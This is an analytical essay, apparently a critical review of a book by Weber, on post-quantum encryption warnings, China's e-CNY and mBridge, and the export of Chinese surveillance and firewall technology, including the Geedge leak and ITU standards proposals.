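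The other warning came on 2 December, when three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems already in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day a British official confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The official would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

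The National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators to look for several cryptographic methods, including the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since nobody has announced a big advance in quantum ones. His reading is careful, but Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not call the listed methods broken and that none of them is approved for US national security systems, so the list may partly repeat existing policy.

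If Valsorda is right, Weber's advice to layer the two kinds of encryption still holds, but for the opposite reason. Weber treated traditional encryption as the fallback in case the new kind failed. In the most widely available hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve, ML-KEM would now protect messages if the elliptic curve failed. The NSA previously discouraged hybrids but now accepts this one.

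An attack that runs on ordinary computers could also come sooner than one that needs a quantum computer. In the example of the exiles, if it came in two years instead of eight, it would expose today's messages for eight of the ten years. Weber also wants democracies to keep using export controls to delay China's quantum computers, but the controls would not stop this kind of attack. There is no public evidence that China has one.

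### Which services have switched?

In July 2025 Weber said that Signal and Apple's iMessage were the only messaging services with post-quantum protection. Weber's report listed WhatsApp, WeChat, Viber, Line, Gmail and Proton Mail as still exposed. Signal first added the protection in 2023, and in October 2025 extended it to the keys that it keeps changing during a conversation. Post-quantum encryption doesn't protect messages on a phone that the police have seized and unlocked. Governments also have many systems to change. A US order of June 2026 requires agencies to protect key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and digital signatures by 2031, and to finish everything else by 2035.

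### One purchase, two records

When a woman in Chengdu pays 20 yuan for noodles with Alipay, she scans the stall's code, and Alipay checks her account and takes the money from her balance or linked bank account. If a bank is involved, the payment also passes through NetsUnion, a clearing house set up under the central bank. Alipay then credits the stall and keeps a record of who paid whom, when and how much. An official who wants that record asks Alipay for it.

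Now she pays with the e-CNY. She scans a code with a wallet app, and 20 yuan moves from her wallet to the stall's on a system that the central bank runs. The state no longer has to go through Alipay to get a record of the payment. Her wallet is linked to her phone number, which in China is registered in her real name, so the authorities can trace the payment to her. The central bank promises "managed anonymity", but Weber points out that this relies on a government with a strong appetite for surveillance to keep its word.

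Commercial banks provide most e-CNY wallets, though Weber writes as if they disappear along with the payment companies. The central bank also has its own app. The e-CNY gives the state a more direct view of transactions, and the middlemen are no longer the only ones with the records.

### Blocked purchases and weak demand

Weber's larger fear is that a government could punish people by restricting what they buy or cutting off their money. The e-CNY would make this easier, but he gives no example of China using it against a dissident. China can block purchases without it. Its courts, for example, stop people who ignore judgments from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets.

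He concedes that in China the new currency would "mainly remove friction", since officials can already get records from Alipay fairly easily. He thinks it would change more in a country with fairly independent banks but leaders who have authoritarian ambitions. Mok's argument that Beijing could simply take over Alipay also suggests that the currency would matter less in China. On the panel, Mok added that the government probably sees no need for a takeover yet.

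Few Chinese consumers had switched to the e-CNY when Weber wrote, because Alipay and WeChat Pay already worked well. The central bank later reported 230 million personal wallets and 3.48 billion payments worth 16.7 trillion yuan by the end of November 2025. The average payment was about 4,800 yuan, which suggests that large payments by companies and government bodies make up much of the value. The number of wallets also does not show how many people use them regularly.

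To make the currency more attractive, the central bank let banks pay interest on e-CNY balances from January 2026. It also began to treat wallet balances as bank deposits, covered by deposit insurance. These changes gave banks a bigger role, the opposite of what Weber expected. The central bank still runs the underlying system and can see payments on it.

### Payments across borders

mBridge is a platform on which banks in different countries can pay each other directly in central bank digital currencies. China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia take part. The Bank for International Settlements, which helped to create it, withdrew in late 2024. Such payments do not need SWIFT, the messaging network that Western governments have used to enforce sanctions, so Weber fears that wide use would weaken sanctions.

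He writes that the e-CNY accounted for nearly 50 per cent of transactions on mBridge. His source dates from April 2023, when the available figures came from a 2022 pilot worth about $22 million. China's central bank says that by November 2025 the platform had handled 4,047 payments worth 387 billion yuan (about $55 billion), and that the e-CNY made up about 95 per cent of the value.

The old figure therefore understates China's dominance of the platform, but the platform is still small. CIPS, China's conventional system for cross-border yuan payments, handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, roughly 450 times as much as mBridge has handled in its whole history. For now, CIPS offers far more capacity to a country trying to avoid sanctions.

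### The digital euro

Weber asks central banks that issue digital money to build in privacy from the start, rather than asking democracies to reject state digital money. His example is the digital euro. For online payments, the European Central Bank plans to replace names with codes so that it can process a payment without knowing who made it, though the customer's own bank would still know. For offline payments, two phones held close together would exchange the money directly, and only the payer and the payee would have the details.

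The offline design protects privacy better because it leaves no central record for a later government to search. The codes protect people only as long as the banks and the central bank keep their information apart, and a new law could require them to combine it. The e-CNY also has an offline mode, but Weber found little explanation of how it would keep users anonymous. In October 2025 the European Central Bank said it could start a digital euro pilot in 2027 and issue the currency in 2029 if EU lawmakers passed the necessary legislation in 2026.

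## How Chinese technology and technical standards spread abroad

Chinese surveillance equipment has spread abroad, while China's quantum networks and digital currency have barely left the country. Weber writes that Chinese AI surveillance products have reached more than eighty countries, including democracies. Researchers disagree about whether countries that buy these products also adopt China's way of governing. A leak from a Chinese firewall company in September 2025 gave them much better evidence on this question.

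### How the sales work

Weber describes how Chinese vendors sell to governments that are short of money, through free trials, subsidized prices, and loans from the Chinese state to pay for the equipment. Ecuador paid for its surveillance system partly in oil.

Vendors also train the people who will use the equipment. Meiya Pico, which makes tools for extracting evidence from phones and computers, has trained police in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. Weber calls these "swing states", meaning countries on the borderline between democracy and autocracy.

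After a few years, changing supplier becomes expensive. A city with 5,000 cameras that work only with their maker's software, for example, would have to replace the software and perhaps the cameras, then retrain its staff. Kuala Lumpur bought a traffic-focused city brain from Alibaba in 2018 and has since expanded its cooperation with China. Weber expects many older smart-city projects to become city brains through upgrades. His example is Barcelona, where Lenovo announced a video-search system in 2024. That system runs on software from the American company Nvidia, so a Chinese export may depend partly on foreign technology.

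### What Beijing gains

Weber sees four benefits for the Communist Party besides profit.

- **Friendly governments survive.** Autocrats are more open than democracies to close security ties with China, so Beijing gains if surveillance helps them stay in power.
- **Data flow back.** Chinese officials could use data that companies collect abroad for intelligence, propaganda or economic planning.
- **Dissidents abroad are easier to find.** Thailand regularly hands Chinese dissidents back, and its police could use Chinese equipment to look for them.
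- **China's model looks normal.** Pakistan, Nepal and Cambodia have all pursued gateways that would send international internet traffic through a point the government controls.

These motives are plausible, but Weber infers them mostly from the likely effects of the exports. He cites no case of foreign police using Chinese equipment to catch someone for Beijing.

### Who buys, and when

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether repressive governments seek out Chinese equipment. They used software to search company websites and news reports for sales of facial-recognition AI between 2008 and 2021, and research assistants checked the results. They counted 1,636 deals, including 250 exports from China and 215 from the United States. China had sold to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, the source of Weber's "more than eighty".

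Because China exports so much in general, the economists tested whether it specialises in surveillance by comparing these deals with trade in other advanced goods, such as robotics and genomics products. They adjusted for the size of each economy and the distance between countries. China's lead over other exporters in the chance of selling to a given country was 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for the other goods. On the same kind of comparison, its surveillance sales also leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies by about 22 points. American sales showed no clear lean towards either autocracies or democracies.

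Autocracies and weak democracies were also about 7 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a given year for each standard-deviation rise in reported unrest that year. The estimate is imprecise. Its 95 per cent margin of error includes zero in the simplest version of the analysis, and the result is still borderline when the economists add more controls. But they found no rise in purchases before the unrest and no similar pattern for American AI, which supports their view that unrest leads governments to buy from China.

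The study is much less informative about what the equipment does once it arrives. Elections became less free and fair in countries that bought more Chinese AI during periods of high unrest. Only 1 of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter buyers. But Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's move towards tighter control. They also found a similar, though less certain, decline among countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, so the buyer's intentions may matter more than the seller's nationality.

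### Can other countries copy China?

In 2019 the analysts Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole argued that China's system was too expensive for most governments to import at scale. They thought Russia's approach at the time would spread more easily, because repressive laws and threats against internet companies cost much less than a national firewall and a dense network of smart cameras.

Polyakova and Meserole doubted that poor countries could buy enough equipment to reproduce China's system. Weber replies that even very poor governments, such as Zimbabwe's, find money for surveillance because they see it as essential to their survival. Russia itself has since come to rely more on filtering equipment and facial recognition. Weber's example shows that poor countries buy some equipment, but not that they can buy enough to reproduce China's system. Chinese credit may also matter less than Weber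 thinks, since Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI.

Minxin Pei argued in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article that China's surveillance rests mainly on a well-organised network of informers, police and security officers. A camera can show that an activist has left home, but someone has to know which activists matter and then stop them. A country that buys the cameras does not get that organisation with them.

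Weber answers that China is not unusual in having a large security force. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, or one agent for every 6.5 counting regular informers and part-time spies. A decade ago, China had about one uniformed officer for every 700 people.

These figures measure different things. The East German ones cover the Stasi, a secret police force that worked alongside the ordinary police, while the Chinese one leaves out informers, who are central to Pei's argument. East Germany also disappeared in 1990, so its staffing isn't evidence of whether today's importers could run a Chinese system. Iran is a better example. Its Basij militia had roughly one million members in 2022, or one for every 89 people, although estimates vary widely. Weber is probably right that some buyers have enough people, but he has not answered Pei's argument for countries with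 weaker security forces. Training can't quickly give those countries a network of informers, although it can teach officers to unlock phones.

Mok had similar doubts about the Great Firewall, the system that filters China's internet. At the Hoover Institution panel, he recalled writing two years earlier that it would be very difficult to export. Cambodia had tried without success to build a similar system with Chinese technology, partly because it did not control its telecoms companies as China does. By the time of the panel, Mok thought China did not need to export the whole system. Chinese companies could train local staff, or a government could pay the companies to do the work themselves.

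Weber also argues, more modestly, that importers can suppress dissent without matching China. An officer who can read an opposition leader's messages can do great harm without a city brain. This is convincing, but it describes the spread of repressive tools rather than of data-centric authoritarianism. Weber notes that some governments with vast surveillance systems use their data haphazardly against individuals. At Hoover he added that authoritarian governments will use any cheap technology that works. If so, restricting Chinese exports would make less difference to them.

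### The Geedge leak

The leaked files came from Geedge Networks, a Beijing company linked to Fang Binxing, who is often called the father of the Great Firewall. The research group InterSecLab examined more than 100,000 documents and found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not identify. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* described earlier evidence of such exports as circumstantial or uncertain.

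Geedge's equipment inspects internet traffic as it passes through a provider's network. Encryption hides the content of messages, but the equipment can often still identify which site someone is visiting or detect the use of a VPN (a tool for getting around blocks). Operators can then block the connection, slow traffic across a whole region or track a single subscriber. In Myanmar, Geedge helped the military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Operators there reportedly monitored as many as 81 million connections at once, which represents fewer than 81 million people because a single phone can open many connections.

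The leak provides better evidence on data than Weber's reading of Chinese law does. Global Voices reported that Geedge employees in China managed clients' systems remotely, and that the company shared data about the clients' internet users with students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This does not prove that the data reached the intelligence services.

Clients may also get new features without a new purchase. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* points out that software updates can pass on capabilities that Geedge first tested in China. In Xinjiang, the company was testing software that maps a person's contacts and detects unusual gatherings. Remote management and updates supply some of the expertise that Pei and Mok thought importers would lack, though the client still needs people to act on the results.

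Pakistan's national firewall has used both Chinese and Western technology. The first firewall, installed in 2018, used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). Geedge replaced it in 2023 after Sandvine pulled out, and an early version of the replacement reused Sandvine's equipment, according to *Shadows of control*, a set of IETF slides on Amnesty's investigation. Amnesty International also found components from Niagara Networks of the United States and Thales of France. Thales replied that its product, which manages software licences, had nothing to do with surveillance.

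Pakistan had a firewall before Geedge arrived, and the cost of changing suppliers did not keep it with Sandvine. Global Voices attributes Sandvine's departure to pressure from US sanctions, and Geedge then took over the business. The case supports Weber's warning that Chinese products offer a way around Western restrictions.

Pakistan also has a separate system for intercepting calls and texts, which Amnesty International describes as coming mostly from German and Emirati suppliers, not Chinese ones. A journalist told Amnesty that after he published a story about corruption, officials visited people he had phoned and asked why he had called them. He now goes months without speaking to his family. His account fits Weber's point that a government can frighten people without matching China. It also fits Pei's point, because the officials had to question people in person.

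### Temu, cameras and Huawei

Some of Weber's other evidence on exports is weaker. He expects Chinese consumer apps to erode privacy abroad, and writes that Google removed the shopping app Temu from its store because it contained malware that could read private messages. He seems to have confused Temu with its sister app, Pinduoduo, which serves shoppers in China. Google suspended Pinduoduo in March 2023 over malware in versions distributed outside Google's store, but Temu remained available. Their shared ownership is a reason to examine Temu carefully, but Pinduoduo's suspension is not evidence that Temu contained the same malware.

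Weber also writes that two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, had about 34 per cent of the world market for surveillance cameras in 2024. His source is a ranking of popular brands by JVSG, which sells software for planning camera systems. The figure is plausible because press reports around 2019 often put the two companies' share at about a third. But JVSG's ranking is not a count of sales, and market share doesn't show how many of the cameras belong to police forces rather than shops or homeowners.

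The claims about Huawei come from a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that the company's technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Weber presents the Zambian case as fact and does not mention that Huawei rejected the allegations. The newspaper found no evidence that Huawei executives in China knew about or directed the work, so its reporting supports the claim that vendors' staff sometimes help clients with repression, but not that Beijing ordered them to.

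### How a standard can spread surveillance

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together. It can also determine what information those products collect. Weber cites a Chinese proposal for a digital identity system in the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that people can enter with a headset. The system would link each user to a real identity and to details such as occupation and social-media accounts. *Politico* reported in 2023 that the state-owned operator China Mobile had proposed it to a group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency.

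A proposal like this becomes an ITU standard only after experts in a study group revise it and member governments approve it. ITU standards are voluntary, but a large country could require every headset sold there to support the identity system. Manufacturers would then have to build it in, and might leave it in the headsets they sold elsewhere because a single design is cheaper. Another country's government could then start using the system without having to persuade anyone to develop it.

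China Mobile's proposal was far from this point. The group that received it could write papers for the ITU's study groups but not adopt standards, and it finished its work in June 2024. Weber does not say what happened to the proposal, so it is evidence of what its sponsors wanted, not of surveillance becoming a global standard.

The choice of organisation matters because governments have the final say at the ITU, where they can ask their allies for votes. Anyone can take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's basic standards. Engineers there look for broad agreement, so a government's engineers have to convince the others. Mok told the Hoover Institution audience that China participates heavily in both kinds of organisation and tries to move work from the open ones to the UN. He said its delegates often present surveillance features as ways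 to fight crime and scams, a goal many other governments share.

Chinese proposals for technical standards don't always succeed. In 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed "New IP", a new design for how networks carry data, at the ITU. Critics feared that it would give states more central control over the internet, and the IETF replied that engineers could improve the existing technology instead. Kerley cited it at Hoover as an authoritarian proposal that failed. Geedge sold its firewalls without any new global standard, so direct sales are probably the more urgent problem.

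### What democracies could do

Weber wants researchers to track Chinese surveillance exports on one regularly updated platform. Several institutes already map these exports, but they keep separate data, and many have not updated it recently. A shared platform would help, but it would miss secretive vendors if it relied on public announcements. Geedge's training material for new staff identified its foreign projects only by region, such as "East Africa" and "South Asia". A platform limited to Chinese companies would also have missed Pakistan's first firewall.

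He also urges democratic governments and civil society groups to take part in standards organisations and oppose proposals that build in surveillance. Mok would put more resources into the open organisations and resist attempts to move their work to the ITU.

At Hoover, an audience member objected that Weber's seven recommendations were all defensive and seemed to offer nothing to people living in autocracies. Weber agreed that with defensive measures alone, democracies could end up reacting to one problem after another. He suggested winning market share with democratic alternatives and giving people in closed countries VPNs and other tools for evading censorship, but said he did not know what else to propose. Mok pointed out that some US funding for such tools had already ended. Winning market share would not be enough by itself either, since companies in democracies can also supply autocracies,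 as the Canadian company Sandvine did.

Weber was more hopeful about countries where people can still challenge the government. In the Philippines, he said, an opposition senator helped stop one Chinese smart-city project by objecting to it in parliament, and the military blocked another at a strategic site in the north. The parliament in Mauritius publicly debated Chinese smart cities. In Belgrade, activists mapped the city's Chinese cameras, and he thought the mapping had helped bring people together during anti-government protests.

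The Philippine objections were about national security, so a supplier from a friendlier country could have satisfied them while offering much the same surveillance. The Belgrade map showed residents where the cameras were, but Weber did not say that the city had removed any.
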